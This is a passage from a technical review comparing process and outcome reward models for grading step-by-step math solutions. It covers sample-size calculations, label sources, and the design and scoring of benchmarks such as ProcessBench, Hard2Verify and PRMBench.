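Sun and colleagues give no error bars and do not say how many cases either test contains. It is still possible to work out how large the tests would need to be. If p₁ and p₂ are two accuracies on separate samples of n independent cases, the gap between them reaches the usual 5% significance level when

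n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Comparison | Test | Gap in points | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM over ORM | steps | 16.1 | 57 |
| OPRM over PRM | outcomes | 10.9 | 137 |
| ORM over PRM | outcomes | 8.2 | 250 |
| OPRM over ORM | outcomes | 2.7 | 2,070 |
| PRM over OPRM | steps | 0.6 | 34,000 |

A few hundred cases would be enough to establish that, on these test sets, the PRM is better than the ORM on steps and worse on outcomes. The OPRM's lead over the ORM on outcomes is less certain. That lead is the only result in the table that suggests the two kinds of label reinforce each other, since an OPRM that only matched the better specialist on each test could have learned the two tasks separately. Sampling one solution to each of the 500 problems would give about 100 correct ones, enough for a balanced test of 200. At that size, the 2.7-point lead would have a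 margin of error of almost 9 points either way. Sampling more solutions per problem would narrow the margin, but by less than if solutions to the same problem were unrelated.

The 0.6-point gap on steps is not enough evidence to rank the PRM above the OPRM. If exactly one of the two evaluators is right on 10% of steps, comparing them case by case on about 10,700 steps would be enough to distinguish them. But nearly all PRM800K solutions have at most one incorrect label, so a balanced test of that size would need more than 5,000 flawed solutions. The test would also cover only one trained copy of each model, and retraining with another random seed might change the accuracy by as much as the gap. The small gap also doesn't show that the two are equally good, because with 1,000 steps the results would be compatible with a PRM that is 4 points better or 3 points worse.

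The paper does not state the score threshold for counting a step as correct. A threshold of 0.5 would put the ORM at a disadvantage on steps because its early scores predict whether the final answer will be right. In its training data, the chance of a right answer was between 25% and 75% for every question. On a question near 25%, a sound first step should score about 0.25 and would count as incorrect.

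The ORM still came last on steps in the ROC curves, which do not depend on a single threshold. However, a pooled curve compares steps from different questions. If a mistake on an easy question lowers the ORM's score from 0.75 to 0.40, that incorrect step still ranks above the sound step at 0.25. This ranking worsens the ORM's step result because the ORM predicts outcomes correctly, as it was trained to do.

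The PRM has the corresponding problem on outcomes. Its 63.5% outcome accuracy depends on the rule used to combine its step scores, which Sun and colleagues do not name. Elsewhere in the paper they use the minimum for best-of-n and the product for weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the product would reject many long but correct solutions. The OPRM scores the whole solution directly and needs no such rule, so part of its 10.9-point lead may come from a poor conversion of the PRM's step scores.

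It is also unclear whether the outcome set has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for each question or only in total. If only in total, an evaluator could gain accuracy by recognising hard questions. Training on answer labels encourages this, although the limits of 1:3 and 3:1 reduce the effect.

### Three kinds of supervision on identical solutions

Lightman and colleagues had the same problem a year earlier. They fine-tuned both their large ORM and their large PRM from GPT-4, but trained the PRM on PRM800K and the ORM on 100 random samples per problem, a set about ten times as large. When each model was used to pick one of 100 samples for questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time and the ORM's 63.8%. The type of supervision was only one of several possible reasons for this gap. Training the ORM on PRM800K's solutions alone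 would have been a problem too, because most of them are wrong, and adding random samples to them did not improve the ORM.

They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM took the place of the human annotators. The small models resembled GPT-4 in design but had about 200 times less compute in pretraining. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and every set of solutions received labels in three ways:

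- **Step labels from the large PRM**, up to the first step it judged incorrect. A step counted as incorrect if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. The cut-off was low because that model leaned slightly towards positive verdicts.
- **Outcome labels from the large PRM**, which were positive only if it judged every step correct.
- **Outcome labels from the final answer.**

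The class problem shows how these labels differ. The table compares the original solution with the version in which a later mistake cancels the one in step 3, assuming that the large PRM detects the step 3 mistake.

| Supervision | Original, answer 83.33 | Cancelling errors, answer 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels from the large PRM | correct, correct, incorrect | correct, correct, incorrect |
| Outcome label from the large PRM | incorrect | incorrect |
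| Outcome label from the final answer | incorrect | correct |

Step labels and outcome labels from the large PRM agree on which solutions are flawed. Only the step labels locate the flaw, so comparing models trained on each measures the value of knowing where the error is. The two kinds of outcome label differ mainly on solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, so comparing models trained on those measures the damage from such solutions.

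Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model by using it to choose among 500 samples per problem, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Step labels gave better results than both kinds of outcome label at every training set size. Outcome labels from the large PRM gave noticeably better results than final-answer labels. The paper plots these results as curves without stating the accuracies.

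This is better evidence than Sun and colleagues' table that step labels themselves help, because the solutions were identical. However, the experiment measured how many final answers were correct after selection, not step accuracy or outcome accuracy. Its labels also came from the large PRM, which makes errors. If the PRM wrongly flagged 2% of correct steps, with each error independent of the others, it would mark 26% of flawless fifteen-step solutions as incorrect. Final-answer labels avoid this problem, at least when the answer checker works.

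The curves also show why it is hard to adjust for quantity afterwards: the number of solutions in a training set is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it. Lightman and colleagues infer from the curves that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. In the same set-up, they compared random solutions with ones chosen mostly because they were wrong but convincing, much as they had done when collecting PRM800K. The chosen solutions made step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

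### Outcome models that agree with step labels

Uesato and colleagues examined whether an ORM can learn to judge steps without seeing step labels. They used 162 solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with 913 human-labelled steps. After each step, they compared the ORM's prediction with two labels, one for whether the steps so far were correct and one for whether the final answer was right. The ORM agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels, which it had trained on, only 77% of the time. Their explanation is that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally to check it.

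Much of the gap could have a simpler cause. Steps 1 and 2 of the class solution have a positive step label and a negative answer label. An ORM that predicts the outcome as well as possible from the steps so far should still score them at about 0.94, which agrees with the step label.

This explanation does not apply at the last step, where the two labels differ only when the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. Uesato and colleagues repeated the analysis on last steps alone, and the ORM's predictions again agreed more with the step labels. They conclude that its predictions tend to reflect whether the whole chain of reasoning is correct.

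However, that result can only have depended on a few solutions. With majority voting, 11.4% of the supervised generator's solutions with right answers contained a reasoning error. At that rate, even if half of the 162 solutions had right answers, only about nine would have labels that differ at the last step.

Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising their result. It may depend on how hard it is to find the answer without written reasoning, and on how rarely wrong reasoning leads to a right answer in mathematics. In a task where wrong reasoning often reaches the right answer, answer labels would teach an ORM less about whether the steps are correct.

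Their 85% is a step accuracy but is not comparable with the 64.3% that Sun and colleagues measured for their ORM. The GSM8K problems are easier, and the set of steps is unbalanced and includes those after the first error. These later steps all count as incorrect, so the ORM has several chances to react to one mistake. In PRM800K it must react at the step where the mistake occurs.

Sun and colleagues repeated the agreement analysis on MATH, with Llemma-7B models trained on PRM800K and on MetaMath, a set of solutions written by ChatGPT. They found the same pattern, but they compared the ORM with a PRM's predictions, whereas Uesato and colleagues had used human step labels. An ORM and a PRM trained from the same base model can agree because they make the same mistakes.

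In the balanced tests, which do use human step labels, the ORM classified 71.7% of outcomes correctly but only 64.3% of steps. These tests used different cases from the agreement result, so they do not refute it, but they make it hard to treat an ORM as a substitute for a PRM on competition mathematics.

### Experiments from 2026

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, kept both the base model and the solutions fixed. They took 80,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd data, labelled them by several methods, and trained a PRM from Qwen3-4B-Base on each set of labels. Their own method needs no rollouts. It measures how much a step s raises a language model's probability of the right answer A to question q, compared with wrong answers W:

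reward = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − mean over W of [log p(W | q, s) − log p(W | q)]

If a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and halves the probability of each wrong one, the reward is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. A step that makes every answer twice as likely has a reward of zero. Lee and colleagues used four wrong answers and averaged over four wordings of the prompt, then rescaled the rewards to between 0 and 1.

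The test sets for the PRMs are ProcessBench, which marks the first wrong step, if any, in each solution, and PRMBench, which covers nine kinds of step-level judgement. In the table, first-error F1 is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it passes a correct one. For the AUC, all steps after the first error count as incorrect.

| Source of labels | Step AUC, MATH part | First-error F1, MATH part | First-error F1, average of four parts | PRMBench score |
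|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 0.759 | 38.8 | 27.7 | 38.8 |
| Rollouts plus progress since the last step | 0.757 | 43.8 | 36.6 | 49.6 |
| Contrastive reward | 0.765 | 39.6 | 34.6 | 58.8 |
| Rollouts for step 1, contrastive reward after | 0.766 | 40.8 | 36.8 | 60.7 |
| Rollouts for step 1, random labels after | 0.379 | 24.9 | 18.7 | 23.2 |

If the random labels are excluded, the choice of method hardly affects the AUC, but PRMBench scores range from 38.8 to 60.7. The contrast arises partly because the AUC covers only the MATH part of ProcessBench, where the first-error scores are also fairly close. Those scores differ more on other parts, such as the grade-school problems, where F1 rises from 35.2 with plain rollouts to 52.0 with the mixed method.

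The exact figures call for some caution because Lee and colleagues chose thresholds by the best F1 on each test set, which inflates every method's score. They also report an average F1 of 39.5 for the contrastive reward in a separate ablation table, but 34.6 in the main results. This 4.9-point difference is larger than several of the gaps between methods.

The PRM trained on random labels shows how strongly position can affect a step AUC. It should have scored about 0.5, the chance level, but it scored 0.379. It could learn little from its labels except how first steps differ from later ones. If it gave first steps lower scores than the rest, it would rank many correct steps below incorrect ones, since first steps are usually correct. For example, if a quarter of the correct steps and none of the incorrect ones were first steps, an evaluator that gave first steps a low score and all other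 steps the same higher score would have an AUC of 0.375. Lee and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but it closely fits the observed AUC.

All the meaningful labels in this experiment are based on the known final answer, and none come from people reading the steps. The comparison shows that the method of turning answers into step labels matters, but not how either method compares with human step labels on the same solutions.

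Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to the OPRM in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They train Qwen3-4B on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of outcome labels. Their comparisons include models trained on step labels alone, on outcome labels alone, and with an outcome label simply added at the last step.

Their own model estimates two probabilities at each step: α, that the step breaks a valid solution, and β, that it repairs a broken one. If v is the probability that the solution is valid, then

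vₜ = vₜ₋₁ × (1 − αₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁) × βₜ

Suppose the class solution has v = 0.96 after step 2, and step 3 has α = 0.9 and β = 0.05. Then v falls to about 0.10. If step 4 has α = 0.05 and β = 0.02, v rises only to about 0.11. An ordinary PRM scores each step separately, so its score could recover at step 4 even though nobody has corrected the total. The formula also lets a label on the final answer influence the estimates for earlier steps.

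This design shares the main weakness of Sun and colleagues' comparison, because the type of label and the source of solutions still vary together. The step labels are for PRM800K solutions, while the outcome labels are for solutions from another collection, AceMath-RM. The outcome labels are also unusual, because a language-model judge had removed cases where the answer and the reasoning disagreed. Gan and colleagues' headline gains are over a released PRM in search and reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence about step accuracy.

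*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model can learn from final-answer labels alone. The training data are the Math-Shepherd solutions, without their rollout labels and marked only by whether each answer was right. After each step, the model estimates the probability eₜ that the solution so far contains an error. Training combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution and compares it with the answer label.

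Combining the step predictions by taking the highest error probability failed in preliminary experiments, even though one wrong step makes a solution wrong. The model learned to make a useful prediction only after the last step and gave a trivial value everywhere else, so it had become an ORM. The labels allowed this because the last prediction can account for the answer by itself.

Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted sum:

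prediction = Σ wₜ × eₜ, where wₜ = exp(eₜ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ / τ)

A small τ brings the sum close to the maximum, and a large τ brings it close to the mean. For error probabilities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95 on the five steps of the class solution, the maximum is 0.95 and the mean is 0.57. With τ = 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.92. Steps with high error probabilities get most of the weight, but every step gets some, so the early ones now affect what the model learns too. Jia and colleagues report that the method located errors better than earlier PRMs trained only on final answers.

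The ORM that scored 64.3% in Sun and colleagues' step test was trained with the same answer label at every token. This is only one way to train on final answers, so the score is not an upper limit on what a model can learn about steps from answer labels.

Answer labels can be less informative on hard problems, however. Jia and colleagues prove that, with a small enough τ, their training objective has the correct step verdicts as its unique optimum. The proof assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when it contains an error, which is false when bad reasoning reaches a right answer. It also assumes a bound on how much more often a sound opening appears in wrong solutions than in right ones. On the trigonometry problem that the GPT-4 generator solved in 0.1% of attempts, a sound opening that did not change the odds of success would appear in 999 wrong solutions for every right one. A training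 set with 32 samples of that problem would probably contain no right solution, so its answer labels would give the model no evidence that the opening was sound.

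## Test sets with step labels: annotated solutions and planted errors

A balanced sample of PRM800K steps, like the one Sun and colleagues used, comes from a single GPT-4 generator and has no labels after the first error. Later test sets use more generators, harder problems or planted errors. For ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, experts annotated solutions written by language models. For PRMBench, a language model planted errors in correct solutions.

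### Building ProcessBench

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two are mostly at olympiad level. Twelve open language models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions.

Some of these models start a new paragraph for every line, while others put several deductions into one paragraph, so "the first wrong step" would mean different things for different models. The team therefore removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones between complete steps of reasoning. Qwen altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team dropped any whose final answer changed.

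Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also compared the final answers with the reference answers so that the team could balance right and wrong answers in the set. The finished set has 3,400 solutions, with 200 right and 200 wrong answers from GSM8K and 500 right and 500 wrong from each of the other three collections.

Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution. They had hesitated over olympiad problems without a reference solution, so they worked with one, unlike the PRM800K annotators. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and missing conditions or justifications.

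Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth. The team discarded the solution if no three experts gave the same label, which removed about 30% of the solutions. It also discarded the wrong answers, under 1%, in which the experts found no error.

These discards probably made the test easier, because experts are most likely to disagree about subtle errors. The first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones, so flawed solutions were probably more likely to be discarded.

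### Right answers with faulty reasoning

ProcessBench balances its solutions by whether the final answer is right, but this leaves more solutions with reasoning errors than without. Every solution with a wrong answer contains an error, because the team removed any that didn't, and many solutions with right answers contain errors too.

| Source | Right / wrong answers | Sound / flawed reasoning | Right answers with flawed reasoning | Outcome accuracy of a perfect judge of reasoning |
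|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 / 200 | 193 / 207 | 3.5% | 98% |
| MATH | 500 / 500 | 406 / 594 | 18.8% | 91% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 / 500 | 339 / 661 | 32.2% | 84% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 / 500 | 241 / 759 | 51.8% | 74% |

The last column follows from the others. A perfect judge of reasoning would reject all 500 Omni-MATH solutions with wrong answers, but also 259 of the 500 with right answers. A test with final-answer labels would count those 259 rejections as mistakes. So on olympiad problems, low outcome accuracy can be a sign of strict judgement.

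The GSM8K figure is based on only seven solutions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7%. But the rise with difficulty is far too large to be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues found this rise for every generator, and no generator had a notably higher rate than the rest.

The shares are less reliable as estimates of how often a typical model reasons badly, because the team avoided taking too many solutions from the weakest or strongest models and may have discarded sound and flawed solutions at different rates. The shares also depend on what counts as an error. Annotators were told to count it as an error when a solution to an olympiad problem found the right number but failed to justify it. Grade-school problems offer fewer chances for this kind of error.

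### Generator, length and position

An evaluator can also gain accuracy from features that correlate with errors. On GSM8K, the clearest such feature is which model generated the solution. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, supplied 37 flawed solutions and 4 sound ones, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied 2 flawed and 21 sound. The best rule that uses only the generator's name has a balanced accuracy of 68% on the GSM8K part. Evaluators do not see the name, but models differ in wording and layout, so an evaluator might recognise a weak model's style.

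This cue is much weaker on Omni-MATH, where the best such rule reaches only 56%. The team left out the least accurate generators for the two olympiad collections, and the share of Omni-MATH solutions that are flawed ranges from 70% to 84% across the remaining generators.

Length is a smaller cue. In the MATH part, 17.8% of flawed solutions have ten or more steps, compared with 8.9% of sound ones. Rejecting every solution that long would give a balanced accuracy of 54%. Long solutions also give an evaluator more chances to mark a correct step as wrong. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench, so part of any drop in scores from GSM8K to OlympiadBench may come from length alone.

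Errors also cluster in the early steps. Many occur in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth steps on the olympiad problems. How much this helps an evaluator depends on which steps count toward the score.

Suppose half of a set of eight-step solutions have no errors, and the rest have their first error equally often on step 2, 3, 4 or 5. A rule accepts steps 1 to 3 and rejects all later ones. If the test scores every step and labels all steps after an error incorrect, the rule accepts 50% of correct steps and rejects 86% of incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 68%. If the test scores steps only up to and including the first error, the same rule rejects only 50% of incorrect steps, and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%. But a rule that rejects only steps 2 to 5 has a balanced accuracy of 74% on this second test.

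### Matching correct and incorrect cases

Matching can make these cues useless. For a test on whole solutions, the tester pairs each flawed solution with a sound solution to the same problem that comes from the same generator and has the same number of steps. For a test on single steps, the tester takes the first wrong step of each flawed solution and the step at the same position in its sound partner. Every position then has equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, so any rule based only on position has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

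Taking equal numbers of sound and flawed solutions from each collection in ProcessBench would leave 1,179 pairs. Requiring both solutions in a pair to come from the same generator would reduce this to 1,078. Most of the lost pairs are from GSM8K, where the number falls from 193 to 126.

Matching by problem takes more annotation, because the tester needs both a sound and a flawed solution to the same problem from the same generator. If experts discard 30% of solutions at random, they keep both members of a pair only 49% of the time. A final set of 1,000 pairs would therefore require about 2,040 candidate pairs and over 12,000 expert readings. Choosing the pairs by final answer before annotation would raise these numbers on hard problems, because at the Omni-MATH rate about half of the solutions chosen as sound would turn out to be flawed.

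Weighting can balance the sample without discarding any labels. If a generator supplied 37 flawed solutions and 4 sound ones, each sound one can count for 37/4 as much as a flawed one. The result then depends heavily on the four sound solutions, so its standard error may be large.

Matching also makes the test less realistic. Some solutions are long because an early mistake led to a detour, and a length-matched set excludes many of these. An evaluator would encounter them in actual use, and might be right to treat a long detour as a warning. Reporting accuracy before and after matching is therefore useful. A large drop suggests that the evaluator relied on the cues, although the matched cases may also be harder to judge.

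### Four units of scoring

Tests with step labels can score an evaluator on every step, only the steps up to the first error, the location of the first error, or the whole solution. The choice can change the result. Suppose an evaluator accepts steps 1 to 3 of the class solution, missing the mistake in step 3, and rejects steps 4 and 5, which depend on that mistake. If steps built on an error count as incorrect, the evaluator is right on four of the five steps. It is right on two of the three steps up to the first error, wrong about the error's location, and right that the solution is flawed.

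The score for guessing also depends on the unit. The table assumes eight-step solutions, half with no errors and half with a first error at step 3 that makes all later steps incorrect. One guesser always answers "correct" and the other tosses a coin for each step. For first-error location, TNR is the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator names the exact step of the first error.

| Unit | Always "correct": accuracy | Always "correct": balanced accuracy | Always "correct": harmonic mean | Coin toss: balanced accuracy | Coin toss: harmonic mean |
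|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 62.5% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Steps up to the first error | 91% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| First-error location | 50% | 50% | 0% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Whole solution | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.8% |

If a coin toss labels each step of an eight-step solution, a sound solution passes only when all eight tosses come up "correct", which has a probability of 1 in 256. The probability of correctly locating a first error at step 3 is 1 in 8. Almost every solution fails, whether sound or flawed, so the average of the accuracies on sound and flawed solutions (balanced accuracy) is still 50%, but their harmonic mean is close to zero.

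A cleverer guesser can do better at locating errors. Suppose it answers "no error" with probability r and otherwise picks one of the n steps at random. It is right on a share r of sound solutions and (1 − r) / n of flawed ones. The harmonic mean is highest when r = 1 / (1 + √n), and its value is then

best harmonic mean from guessing = 2 / (1 + √n)²

ProcessBench's F1 is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on correct solutions. On eight-step solutions, a guesser that picks steps at random can reach an F1 of 13.6%. If a quarter of all errors fall on one particular step, a guesser that names that step whenever it reports an error can reach 22%. A score of 30% on ProcessBench's olympiad problems is therefore poor, but better than guessing.

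### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from 80 recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the team kept 200 after removing those that were unusable or consisted of a few very dense steps. Of the 200, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, which usually require a proof, so comparing final answers would not be enough to grade them.

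The 52 annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, had the official solutions as references. Each solution went through one round of annotation and three of review. Grading took 90 minutes on average. A step is correct only if its calculations and logic hold and any theorem it uses applies. Any step based on an earlier error is incorrect, even if its own logic is sound. A proof that leaves out a case may contain no false sentence, so the annotators mark its last step as incorrect.

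The set has 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect steps. The published rates for whole solutions are consistent with 42 sound and 158 flawed solutions. Therefore, 58% of steps are correct, but only 21% of solutions are sound. Flawed solutions average about five incorrect steps each, so most incorrect steps come after the first error. An evaluator that rejects every step after a mistake therefore gets credit several times for the same mistake.

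The table shows some of the results, with percentages rounded to one decimal.

| Evaluator | Step TPR | Step TNR | Step balanced accuracy | Step harmonic mean | First-error harmonic mean | Whole-solution balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 52.5 | 85.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 74.6 | 60.6 | 83.9 |
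| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 78.2 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0 | 48.4 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 26.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 55.8 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 66.8 |

The first four are general language models prompted to judge, and the last two are PRMs. GPT-5 led on all three tasks. The models are from 2025, so the results are more useful for comparing the units of scoring than for judging current evaluators.

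The ranking of the models depends on whether they are scored on steps, first errors or whole solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than gpt-oss-120B at judging steps but worse at locating the first error. UniversalPRM-7B was better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at judging steps but worse at locating the first error and judging whole solutions. However, the PRM percentages seem to come from only 100 solutions, 18 of them sound, probably because the team had used another 100 to choose the thresholds. If the sample was that small, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B led on whole solutions by accepting ten sound solutions instead of UniversalPRM-7B's five, although it also accepted three more flawed ones.

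Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B locates errors better than chance. Its harmonic mean is 37.3%, while the best that guessing can achieve is about 12% for solutions averaging 9.3 steps. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the model does much worse than chance because they take 50% as the score of a random guess on every task. Its balanced accuracy on the same task, 41.8%, is lower than the 50% that constantly answering "no error" would earn. At its chosen threshold, the model also rejects many sound solutions.

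The generator is a strong cue to correctness here as well. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are entirely correct, compared with 38 of the other 128. A rule that rejects everything by Claude Sonnet 4 and accepts the rest would have a balanced accuracy of about 67% on whole solutions, the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The generators also make different errors. The evaluators caught Claude Sonnet 4's most easily and Gemini 2.5 Pro's least easily.

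Even with a fixed unit, the score depends on how the tester questions the model. When Pandit and colleagues took the first error from a model's step-by-step verdicts instead of asking for it directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean rose from 52.5% to 62.8%, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2% to 33.6%. More reasoning helped, with gpt-oss-120B's harmonic mean on steps rising from 61.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6% at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made no meaningful difference.

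### Planted errors in PRMBench

Finding natural errors takes many hours of expert reading. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, avoided most of this work by starting with fully correct solutions from PRM800K and prompting GPT-4o to rewrite them with errors. The prompts covered eight types:

- redundant steps and circular reasoning
- statements that contradict known facts, or other steps
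- rules borrowed from a domain where they do not apply
- false statements made with great confidence
- missing conditions, and subtle alterations meant to deceive

A ninth category contains 165 correct solutions that reach the answer by different routes, and tests whether an evaluator accepts all of them.

A program removed output with the wrong structure. Five volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent then checked 10% of the set. They approved the change in over 92% of cases and agreed in over 98% that the new solution differed from the original. The final set has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 step labels. Solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 contain errors.

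The main score, PRMScore, combines two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for incorrect steps. Each is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for its class. The published results fit a simple average of the two:

PRMScore = (F1 for correct steps + F1 for incorrect steps) / 2

PRMScore depends on the base rate because it uses precision. About 84% of steps are correct, so a coin toss has an F1 of about 63 for correct steps and 24 for incorrect ones, which gives a PRMScore of 43. Accepting every step gives F1 scores of 91 and 0, and a PRMScore of 46. Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50, so they describe some models as worse than random when they are slightly better.

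| Evaluator | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 | 70.6 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.0 | 49.8 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 93.8 | 38.7 | 66.3 | 68.2 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 51.5 | 61.1 | 56.3 | 47.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0 | 13.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

Most PRMs are biased towards labelling steps "correct", as are many evaluators on Hard2Verify. ReasonEval-7B and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accept at least 95% of correct steps and reject only about 17% of incorrect ones on average. The general language models have the same bias, but it is weaker.

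PRMScore partly rewards this tendency. GPT-4o has the highest balanced accuracy in the table but the third-highest PRMScore, behind two evaluators that miss more errors. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B is the only evaluator that rejects incorrect steps more reliably than it accepts correct ones. It has the lowest PRMScore, even though its balanced accuracy is higher than that of RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B.

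Some of the apparent bias comes from the definition of an error. Almost a quarter of the solutions are used to test for redundant or circular steps, which can be true, so it is reasonable for a PRM trained to judge correctness to accept them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rejected 5.4% of the steps labelled negative in the redundancy category, but 50.6% in the category for contradicting known facts. The results for Skywork-PRM-7B need more caution because the paper prints a TNR of 42.7% in one table and 79.7% in another.

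### Control and artificiality

When testers plant errors in correct solutions, they choose the type of mistake and know where it begins. They can include as many examples of rare types as of common ones. Each altered solution can also be paired with its original, which solves the same problem and has identical steps up to the change. A tester could compare an evaluator's scores for the original and altered versions of a step, which removes most of the effect of differences between problems.

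However, the matching in PRMBench does not remove every cue. GPT-4 wrote the original steps and GPT-4o wrote the errors, so an evaluator might notice a change of style. One remedy would be to have GPT-4o also reword some correct steps without changing their meaning. An evaluator that relied on style would then reject those too. Another problem is that GPT-4o is among the evaluators tested, and it may judge errors it wrote differently from errors written by other models.

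The planted text can also be odd. One sample in the paper asks for the product of four terms of the form 1 + cos(kπ/8), which is 1/8. GPT-4o added a detour that uses the formula for a sum of two sines where the problem needs a product. The solution then includes a comment that this does not help, still reaches 1/8, and ends with the statement that "the mistake didn't change the value" of the answer. A general language model that reads the whole solution before judging could infer from the last line that there was an error.

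The labels in this sample are debatable too. The formula for the sum of sines is a true identity, and the next two steps apply it correctly, but all three have negative labels. The first false calculation comes after them. An evaluator that accepted those three steps would be right if each step were judged by its own truth. The closing line about the mistake has a positive label.

Planted errors also fall in different places from natural ones. The first error in PRMBench comes at step 7.8 on average, while ProcessBench's errors are concentrated in the first six steps. An evaluator's score on one set is therefore not a reliable estimate of its score on the other. PRMBench is better for comparing types of error, and ProcessBench and Hard2Verify are better for estimating how well an evaluator catches the mistakes that models really make.

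### Accuracy by step position

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, used PRMBench to test whether a PRM and a value model, which predicts later success, detect errors better at some positions than others. The PRM was better at detecting early errors and the value model at detecting late ones.

Their own model, BiRM, produces both kinds of score and adds them, with a weight on the value score. It detected errors better than either of the others at every position. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't state the accuracies, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

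A plausible reason for the value model's pattern is that a generator still has many steps to recover after an early mistake, so its chance of reaching a right answer may remain high. Near the end, few steps remain, so the chance of success is a better guide to whether the solution is correct.

Song and colleagues found that PRMs generally improved gradually as errors came later, while proprietary language models stayed about the same. One of their two named examples, Math-Shepherd-7B, was trained on rollout labels, so Chen and colleagues would class it as a value model. The two findings agree for that model but disagree for PRMs that judge the steps so far.

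Both analyses measure accuracy only on incorrect steps, which is the TNR at each position. This is a weakness because an evaluator whose scores fall as a solution gets longer would reject more late errors, but also more correct late steps. To tell this pattern apart from better judgement, a tester would also need the TPR at each position, or a separate AUC for each position.

### Errors in the labels

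Step labels contain mistakes too, and these set a limit on the accuracy an evaluator can reach. Suppose a share a of the cases labelled correct are really incorrect, and a share b of those labelled incorrect are really correct. If the evaluator's own mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, then

measured balanced accuracy − 50% = (1 − a − b) × (true balanced accuracy − 50%)

The same formula holds for the AUC. If 8% of negative labels and no positive ones are wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 96%, and one with a true balanced accuracy of 80% scores 77.6%. Random label errors therefore make good evaluators look more alike. Label errors that an evaluator shares with the annotators raise its score instead, because missing what they missed counts as correct.

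The 8% matches the share of PRMBench solutions that the volunteers did not approve, but it is only a rough guide to label noise. A change could fail their check because it was implausible or of the wrong type, even if it was an error. But they judged whole solutions and could have overlooked a single mislabelled step. Three other volunteers took the test on 450 solutions, and their PRMScore was 83.8. The missing 16 points may reflect both faulty labels and the volunteers' own mistakes.

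ProcessBench's agreement rule protects against careless mistakes by one expert, but less well against errors that many experts overlook. Suppose a solution has a subtle early error and an obvious later one, and each expert independently has a 30% chance of missing the early error and marking the later one. Three of five experts will then agree on the wrong step about 16% of the time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some error locations may be wrong, especially for olympiad problems. In Hard2Verify, each reviewer could catch errors that earlier annotators had missed, but the paper gives no disagreement rate from which to estimate the remaining noise.

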